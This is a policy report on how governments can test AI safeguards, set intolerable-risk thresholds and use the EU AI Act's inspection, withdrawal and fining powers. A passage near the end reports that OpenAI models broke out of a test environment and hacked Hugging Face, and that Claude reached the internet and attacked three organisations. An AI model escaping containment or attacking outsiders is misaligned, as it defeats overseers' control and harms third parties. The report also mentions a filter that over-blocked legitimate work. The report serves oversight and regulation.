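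Testers should then run these questions on the version people in the country will use, through ordinary local accounts and through each reseller and major product. A provider may apply different filters in different products, or change them after the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend new reviews after major releases and serious incidents, plus continuous automated checks for changes in how a hosted service behaves. Running a few dozen questions each week would be a cheap way to start these checks.

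### What to ask for before admission

A government can base its demands on FAR.AI's published minimum standard. At least some developers already use each defence in it, so a company would have trouble calling any of them impossible. Whether officials can order such measures or only ask for them depends on the country's law.

| What the country can ask for | How to retest it |
|---|---|
| Refusal training in the country's languages | Native speakers write new harmful and harmless questions, and people grade the answers |
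| Better filters for a named harm | Experts repeat the attack that worked, then spend a fixed number of hours on new ones |
| Account monitoring and closure | Testers misuse ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff, and count the attempts before closure; then they try to return |
| Identity checks for the most dangerous functions | Testers try to sign up with false or incomplete details |
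| A deadline for repairs | Officials report a weakness, time the repair and check it on the public version |
| Equal safeguards at resellers and in products | Testers run the same questions through every channel |
| Notice of changes to the model or filters | Automated weekly tests look for changes the provider did not announce |
| For open weights, removal of dangerous knowledge before release | Testers retrain the model and see whether the ability comes back |

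Retests need new attacks because a provider can block a known attack without fixing the underlying weakness. They also need harmless questions because a filter can improve its score by blocking more legitimate work, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did.

The request about open weights is useful only before the developer publishes them. If retraining restores the ability, the country can ask the developer to offer the model only as a hosted service, where the other measures in the table can still work.

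## Setting and applying a threshold for intolerable risk

Once a government has test results for a model and its safeguards, it needs a limit to compare them with. An intolerable-risk threshold is the level of risk, after safeguards, above which nobody should deploy the model. AI companies set most of the thresholds in use today. When a model crosses one, the company usually adds safeguards and releases it anyway.

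### What a threshold can measure

The simplest threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, such as the EU AI Act's limit of 10²⁵ operations. Developers can calculate this without testing the model for dangerous capabilities, which makes it convenient for choosing models to study more closely. But it is a poor basis for refusing models, because it doesn't account for safeguards or whether anyone can download the weights. It also excludes the computation used to run the model after training. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites cyber-range tests in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%.

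A capability threshold describes something a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, called High and Critical. In hacking, a model is High if it can automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Such thresholds are close to what testers measure, but a score can fall so near the threshold that testers can't tell whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic had decided in advance that a model may multiply people's scores on biological protocols by at most 2. Its Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, and the company published no margin of error.

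An outcome threshold sets a level of harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier models, require companies to reduce catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53 the harm must come from a single incident, so a million separate frauds of $2,000 each would not count, even though they total $2 billion. Governments care most about outcomes, but nobody can observe them before release, so they must be estimated from test scores.

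A categorical prohibition rules something out regardless of its benefits. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but officials need a capability test to recognise a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A prohibition on such models is therefore only as reliable as the test.

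### What the companies promised and what they wrote

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The commitment left each company to decide which risks were severe and which mitigations were adequate. The American evaluation organisation METR later compared 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that nine have capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

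The three leading American developers have revised their rules since the Seoul summit. OpenAI kept its 2025 framework and added the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with new laws. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from July. The table compares their rules on misuse.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
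|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Preparedness Framework 2, plus the governance framework | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Thresholds | High and Critical for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, which the governance framework restates as tiers 2 and 3 | "Critical" levels for weapons, hacking and manipulation, plus a lower "tracked" level for weapons | Two levels for chemical and biological weapons, none for hacking |
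| When the company accepts the remaining risk | When it judges the risk acceptable after safeguards, with a safety margin | When it judges the risk acceptable given the safeguards, the scope of release and other available models | When it judges that the benefits justify the risk |
| Effect of rivals' models | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if others release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards | Similar models with few safeguards make the added risk of a release "likely low" | They may justify a release, but the board and an oversight trust must approve if this argument plays a major role |

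The provision on OpenAI's rivals drew particular attention when it appeared, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Google DeepMind also allows itself to accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it decides the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The first version also committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate measures in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest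 protections will set the pace of development. It still promises to delay in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead in building AI that can automate AI research. A receiving country can no longer rely on an unconditional promise that Anthropic will keep risk below a fixed level.

These differences affect what happens to actual models. In April 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in hacking, added safeguards and opened a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the simulated company attack, three times as often as GPT-5.5, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which has no hacking threshold. Anthropic did limit the later Mythos 5 to selected partners without a threshold requiring it, but a foreign government could not have predicted that decision from the policy.

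In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached Critical, the highest threshold. OpenAI has since released models in the Astra line, so failing to rule out Critical did not amount to a ban on release.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are expected to determine whether a model's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's governance framework, its public summary under the Code, shows how one company does this. OpenAI assigns the model to a tier according to its capabilities, treating the best performance its testers obtained as the minimum it can do and allowing a safety margin. It then judges the risk that remains after safeguards, and does not deploy the model if that risk is above an acceptable level. It also records why it accepted the risk and which foreseeable changes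 would invalidate that justification. A foreign regulator should ask for this record, because it would show when to test the model again. However, OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and the safety organisation Concordia AI use three risk zones. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a green model is fit for routine deployment with monitoring, and a yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is red, its developers must suspend development or deployment until they have reduced the risk. These zones are easier for a government to use than the American frameworks because each one specifies what to do. The lab tested 18 models in 2025 and put none in the red zone.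 None reached the yellow zone for hacking, but those tests took place more than a year before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 company frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the most detailed and most critical comparison of these frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores predate the 2026 revisions. But most companies could have done much better, since one that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%.

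### Turning test results into expected harm

Google DeepMind's hacking threshold, as worded in 2025, refers to harm, while OpenAI's refers to ability, so the same model could cross one and not the other. To express the companies' thresholds in a common unit, Anterola and colleagues propose using expected harm per year for misuse.

The method starts with a list of attack routes, such as phishing or ransomware. For each route, the expected harm is

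N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. The analyst calculates this with and without the model, subtracts the second figure from the first, and adds up the differences across all routes:

added harm = Σ (N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀).

The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it. Finally, the analyst multiplies the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through a programming interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

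For hacking, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten attack routes and estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add.

| Release | Added harm per year, central estimate | Range across the interval for cybercrime costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
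| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Access for vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

These figures are compared with a threshold of $1 billion, borrowed from SB 53. To get below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Testers can check concrete measures of this, such as how many criminals get through identity checks and how often jailbreaks work.

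The dollar figures are much less reliable. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that many of the inputs are their own estimates, that they chose the figures for the ten routes so that they add up to $500 billion, and that they have no source for the release factors. The result for vetted users depends on the assumption that vetting removes 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled attackers. They make a strong claim only about public access, where the whole interval is above $1 billion. That threshold is easy to exceed, because it is 0.2% of their estimate of cybercrime and because they are comparing a worldwide yearly total with a legal limit for one incident.

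Their calculation also depends little on how the model performs in tests. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, business email fraud and other common crimes. By their estimates, a model that completed The Last Ones six times in ten would add $67.9 billion in harm, and one that never completed it would still add $49.9 billion. They also leave out AI's help to defenders, which may be greatest against these common crimes. If defensive AI cancelled half of the harm from common crimes, the $67.9 billion total would fall to $43.1 billion.

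Another choice, counting only the attempts the model adds, makes the phishing estimate too low. Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed, each causing $10,000 in harm. The model adds 16 million attempts, of which 12% succeed, causing $19.2 billion in harm. If existing criminals also used the model and raised their success rate to 12%, the general formula would give $35.2 billion in added harm.

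### A simpler trigger for hacking

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on these sums. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed The Last Ones, within 100 million tokens per attempt, at a rate distinguishable from zero. They require the lower end of the confidence interval for that rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run.

That precaution has no effect, because with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. Kimi K3 would have crossed the threshold with its single success in ten attempts. The rule can also miss a dangerous model, since one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. A government that wants to use this trigger should ask for more attempts and set a minimum success rate above zero.

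### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence for a numerical estimate of the risk from biological weapons. Cybercrime leaves records of attempts, successes and losses, which analysts can use to correct bad estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted, so nobody has observed how often a whole attack succeeds, and casualty figures are hypothetical.

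One analysis divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each to get the overall chance. Models help most with planning, where the main barrier is information. But if a group already had an 80% chance of getting through that stage, perfect help with it would make the group's overall chance of success only 1.25 times as high. Help with obtaining materials, preparing a weapon or delivering it could matter far more, because success at those stages is much less likely to begin with. Testers also have the fewest good measures for those stages.

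The protection offered by the later stages may not last, because laboratory robots and design software are lowering some of the physical barriers and an attacker may have several ways to get a pathogen. Anterola and colleagues outline a future threshold that a model would cross if experts estimated that it, for example, doubled an attacker's chance of success, mainly by helping with the hardest stages. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that several companies accept.

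### A worked example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. A country faces 1,000 attacks of one kind each year. Of these, 2% succeed, and each success costs €0.5 million:

1,000 × 0.02 × €0.5 million = €10 million.

If a new model goes on public sale, attackers will make 1,500 attempts and 3% will succeed:

1,500 × 0.03 × €0.5 million = €22.5 million.

The model therefore adds €12.5 million a year. This becomes €1.25 million under restricted access (a factor of 0.1) and €25 million with open weights (a factor of 2). The factor applies only to the added harm, because the first €10 million occurs whether or not anyone releases the model. Multiplying the total of €22.5 million by 0.1 would give €2.25 million, which would wrongly imply that a restricted release prevents most existing crime.

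Suppose the government tolerates up to €6 million of added harm a year. The table shows how its decision depends on the inputs.

| Assumption | Restricted access | Public access | Open weights | What the government tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €1.25 million | €12.5 million | €25 million | Restricted access only |
| The success rate stays at 2% | €0.5 million | €5 million | €10 million | Restricted and public access |
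| 1,100 attempts, of which 2.2% succeed | €0.21 million | €2.1 million | €4.2 million | All three |
| Restricted access leaks, so its factor is 0.5 | €6.25 million | €12.5 million | €25 million | None |

The decision on public access depends on whether attackers succeed 2% or 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, testers would need about 3,800 attempts with the model and as many without it. Cyber-range tests often use ten attempts. Before deciding, a government should therefore calculate the result with several plausible values for each uncertain input. If changing an input changes the decision, the government should spend its testing budget on measuring that input.

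### Marginal or total risk

If an equally capable open-weight model is already in circulation when the invented country considers the new one, the new model's marginal risk (the danger it adds) may be close to zero. In that case, refusing the new model would deprive honest users of it without stopping many criminals. This is the best argument for judging models by marginal risk. It is stronger for a receiving country than for a developer, because the country usually had no say in the earlier release.

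However, the starting point rises with each new model. If five models released in succession each add €5 million, each stays under a €6 million limit, but together they add €25 million. Companies can also use each other's weak safeguards as an excuse. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if developers measure their risk against their competitors'.

A fixed starting point prevents this drift because small increases measured from it add up over time. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline world whose best AI models are those of 2023. But a government cannot use a fixed starting point to determine whether refusing one particular model would reduce harm today.

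A government can use both measures for different decisions. Marginal risk is the better guide to whether to refuse a model, while the total risk added since a fixed date is better for deciding how much to spend on defences and when to press exporting governments to restrain further releases. Anthropic does something similar in its reports, where it promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its share of that risk is small.

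Regulators should be wary of claims that a model adds little risk because another is "already available". Kimi K3's weights were public but too large for most people to run. An equally capable hosted model with poor safeguards could still have added a lot of risk, because anyone with an account could have used it.

### Numbers or categorical limits

A government that sets its threshold in numbers has to state its assumptions. If a minister considers €12.5 million of added harm tolerable, opponents can dispute the figure or the judgement. They have little to dispute if the minister says only that the risk is "acceptable". Officials can also use the numbers to compare a model's risk with other dangers and to work out how much a safeguard would have to reduce it.

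But expected harm is an average, so it can obscure a rare disaster. In the invented example, suppose one successful attack in 1,000 caused an extra €500 million of damage, perhaps by shutting down hospitals. This would raise the average cost of a successful attack by only €0.5 million. A government might well fear that rare attack more than many small thefts that add up to the same damage, but expected harm treats them as equal. For biological weapons, the estimates would also look more precise than the evidence allows, and people could get the result they wanted by choosing the inputs.

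Defenders of categorical limits add that a firm rule is easier to hold to when a powerful company or an ally wants an exception. But a limit can be too broad. A ban on any model that might help a novice with a biological weapon would have taken several models released in 2025 away from doctors and researchers. If the limit is vague, people will argue about whether a model has crossed it.

Numerical thresholds seem better suited to fraud and common hacking, where losses happen often enough for analysts to correct their estimates. For attacks that could kill thousands, a government would do better to specify which capability it will not accept in a widely available model, and require convincing evidence that the model lacks that capability or that safeguards block it. The government would still need to decide in advance what happens if the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both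 treated models as having crossed a biological threshold when they could not rule out that the models had done so, and a government can adopt the same rule.

### Who may set the limit

Companies have the best claim to set the threshold on technical grounds. They know their models, and they wrote thresholds before most governments did. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. A company can also update a threshold faster than a parliament can amend a law.

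The drawback of speed is that the company can also move a limit that its own models have reached. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that, on a literal reading of its upper biological threshold, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help. Anthropic thought the wording failed to capture the risk it had in mind, and replaced it in May. A model now reaches the threshold only if it can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists throughout the work on a new weapon. The new version is clearer and may well describe the danger better, but a developer that earns money from a model should not be the only one to decide whether the old limit was a mistake.

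Laws that refer to company frameworks do not fully solve this. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for exceeding a limit that applies to every company. The exporting government could impose such a limit, and it has better access to the model than any foreign state. But its first duty is to its own citizens, and the American benchmark for reviewing models is classified.

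The receiving country can argue that it should set the limit because its people would bear the harm, and would also lose the benefits if it refused the model. However, a small government may lack the expertise to set a sensible limit, and it may present protection of a local company as a safety measure. If countries set different limits, developers may serve the most lenient ones first. Anthropic, itself a developer, thinks that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety argument is good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

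On balance, the receiving country should set the limit and the developer should supply the evidence. A shared international minimum would help countries that can't do the analysis themselves, as long as each could still choose a stricter limit. Anterola and colleagues propose such a minimum across companies but note that nobody yet has the power to enforce one.

### Why countries can reach different decisions

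Two countries can use the same method, test results and limit and still reach different decisions about a model. In the invented example, the first country would lose an extra €12.5 million a year and refuse public access. Suppose a second country also faces 1,000 attacks but patches its computers faster, so only 0.5% succeed. The model again raises both the number of attacks and the success rate by half, to 1,500 and 0.75%. The added harm is about €3.1 million, well within the €6 million limit.

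The harm a model adds can also depend on local DNA screening, language and resellers' filters. The benefits also vary by country. A country with few doctors may gain more from a medical assistant than one with many, and could reasonably accept more risk in return.

The threshold for intolerable risk may differ between countries because people disagree about how much risk is worth accepting. A government may also set it in proportion to the size of its country's economy, since a loss that is minor for a large economy could be serious for a small one.

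A country's decision about whether to allow a model matters least when the weights are open, because attackers abroad can use the model against it either way. Its government might therefore conclude that the developer should never have published the weights, but still let its hospitals and companies use them.

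## The European Union's powers to inspect, restrict and withdraw a model

A government that has set a limit on risk also needs legal power over a developer that may have no staff or servers on its territory. The EU has had such power since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the right to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Under *Article 88* of the Act, only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it does so through its AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers.

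### When a foreign developer comes under the Act

The Act applies to a developer outside the EU once it places a model on the EU market. Launching only in the United States doesn't place the model on the EU market, but another firm's product built on the model still can. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission's final guidelines tie every example of market entry to the EU.

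The European Commission also treats some models that a company uses only internally as placed on the market. This applies if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, so the Commission should hear about many frontier models while they are still in training. The developer can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a rejected argument doesn't delay them. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if that model matches the most advanced ones. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

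Before release, a developer outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, so that the Commission can send its requests to someone local. Articles 53 and 55 contain most of the remaining duties.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model outside the systemic-risk class | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
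| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, including with simulated attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

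The duties in the last four rows cover determined misuse. Providers must address risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and offensive hacking, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer may not charge for it. A model with systemic risk gets no exemption, so on paper a Chinese company that offers a frontier open-weight model in the EU has the same duties as OpenAI.

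The rules leave a temporary gap for older models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### What a signatory submits, and when

The Act describes the duties in general terms, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a company can meet them. Drafting groups chaired by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the Code's chapter on severe risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. As of May 2026, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed (Christoph, 2026). A company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it meets the duties, and can expect more requests for information.

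Signatories must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The report describes the systemic risks the company identified, how it analysed them and what it did to reduce them. The company must complete the whole risk process before it releases a new model in this class and again before a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

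Certain events trigger later reports. A signatory has two days to report that its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

The company can launch without waiting for the AI Office's opinion, because the Model Report is not an application for approval. If the company submits the report the day before the launch, officials will be reading it while customers are already using the model.

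### From dialogue to a request for information

The AI Office's mildest measure is the "technical compliance dialogue", which it can hold without first meeting a legal condition. Since August 2025 it has used these dialogues to discuss with providers how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them "a first tool of choice". The AI Office promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

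Beyond this, the AI Office has three formal powers. Before using any of them, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The dialogue is optional, so a company can't block an evaluation by refusing to talk.

The European Commission's first formal power is to request documents and information, as set out on its *Article 91* page. It can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, or for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. It can also ask on behalf of the scientific panel if the panel gives good reasons. The Commission must tell the provider the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines. The provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

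If a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a penalty only if it still doesn't answer, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### Evaluation with access to the model

The second power lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds. One is that the provider's information was not enough to judge compliance. The other, which covers only models in the systemic-risk class, is the need to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

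Article 92 mentions access through an API and to source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, the Commission can also ask for access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Few of the voluntary testers described earlier get nearly this much access.

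The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the provider could see the private test questions and train its next model to handle them.

The provider has some protection. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the request must give reasons and set a deadline, which the provider can ask to extend. Outside experts must keep the provider's secrets and declare their interests. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with this or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object if it thinks an expert is not independent or not qualified, but it has no veto.

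### Orders to mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall

The third power is to request measures. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 93* page is "may request", which sounds optional for the company, but the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. There are three kinds of measure:

- The provider must comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative.
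- It must reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level.
- It must restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

All three measures must be "necessary and appropriate", but only the second requires an evaluation first. Oddly, on a literal reading, the Commission could demand a withdrawal without testing the model but would have to test it before demanding a better filter. A company would surely argue in court that the Commission must try a milder measure first, and the Commission would have a much stronger case with test results.

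A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where a company can settle a case by changing its conduct without a formal finding that it broke the law. The commitments could include many of the safeguard requests suggested earlier, such as a deadline for fixing jailbreaks.

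Providers also have the procedural rights that EU market surveillance law gives to other businesses, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These rights protect providers against hasty orders but also slow the Commission down. Even a prompt recall can't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

### The size of a fine

Commentaries disagree about the maximum fine for refusing information or access. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, lower than for other breaches. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, contains no such lower tier. It has one maximum, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

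- breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- fails to answer a request for information, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give access for an evaluation.

The 3% limit exceeds the €15 million limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would be more than €9 billion, by Christoph's estimate. A small developer with almost no revenue could still be fined up to €15 million. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually grow until the company complies, but it sets no rate for them.

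The Commission must send its preliminary findings to the provider before imposing a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the documents behind the findings. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's documents without redactions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years from the breach to act. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

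### Models that are not yet on the market

Article 92 of the AI Act does not require a company to submit a model before release or to wait while the Commission tests it. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* is therefore too broad in saying that the Commission can now demand to evaluate models before they are released in the region. Article 92 refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which leaves the timing open, but other parts of the Act suggest that the power does not cover models before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) excludes the same activities from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

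The claim could be right in some situations. A model may already count as on the market because of how the company uses it internally, or because a few European customers have it before the public launch. The Commission could then evaluate it before most people get access. A developer can also agree to provide early access. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it, but the Commission did not yet have the power to require access.

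Holding back a release is a separate matter from testing the model. The relevant provision is in the Implementing Regulation rather than the Act. Article 5(3) of that regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission can do this before it opens formal proceedings. It needs two things:

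1. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.
2. There must be a prima facie infringement, meaning that on a first look at the evidence the provider appears to have broken the Act.

The second condition matters most before release. A developer that failed to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk might meet it. If the developer had notified the Commission and submitted a careful Model Report, the Commission would have to find another infringement, however dangerous the model was. It could argue that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, since the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers those that arise from development. But how far the duties apply during development is unsettled. Orrick noted in 2025 that the Commission had said the AI Office would clarify this.

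The provision's legal basis is also weak. The Commission based the Implementing Regulation on two articles of the Act that authorise it to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. A developer could argue that a power to keep a product off the market is more than a procedure, and that only the EU's legislators could have created it. Article 101 also does not list defying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to base any fine on the underlying infringement.

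The Act therefore gives the Commission no general power to hold a model back until someone has tested it. At most, the Commission can hold a model back in an emergency if the company also appears to have broken the rules, and a court might decide that it lacks even this power.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. He describes the Commission's earlier approach as very cooperative.

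Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but didn't name the developers. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

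The next round concerned accidents rather than misuse. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the model repository Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

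In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although some headlines have called this an investigation. Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to open them against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92, an order to restrict or withdraw a model, or a fine.

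If proceedings open, they may determine how far the Act applies before a model is released. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two incidents, because both happened during testing, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Bloomberg's sources suggested a counterargument, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their own internal research. If the EU's courts accepted it, the Commission would have a much better basis for acting on a dangerous model before its launch; otherwise, the research exclusion would protect a developer until it had a product on the market.

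### Whether the Commission is too slow or too trusting

In November, several civil society groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, remove models from the market and impose fines. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results.

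The second objection is more serious. The provider calculates whether its model crosses the threshold, chooses the tests, writes the Model Report and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission can evaluate a model for compliance only if the provider's information is insufficient, and a thorough but wrong report may look sufficient. The scientific panel can raise an alert, and the AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool and a channel for firms that build on the models, but these help only if someone outside the company's management notices the problem.

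The Commission has started slowly compared with the pace of model releases, but quickly by the standards of EU regulation. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the hosted version, while a provider gets at least 21 days just to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. By 6 December, the Commission had been sending requests for 15 weeks without testing anything. When it began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

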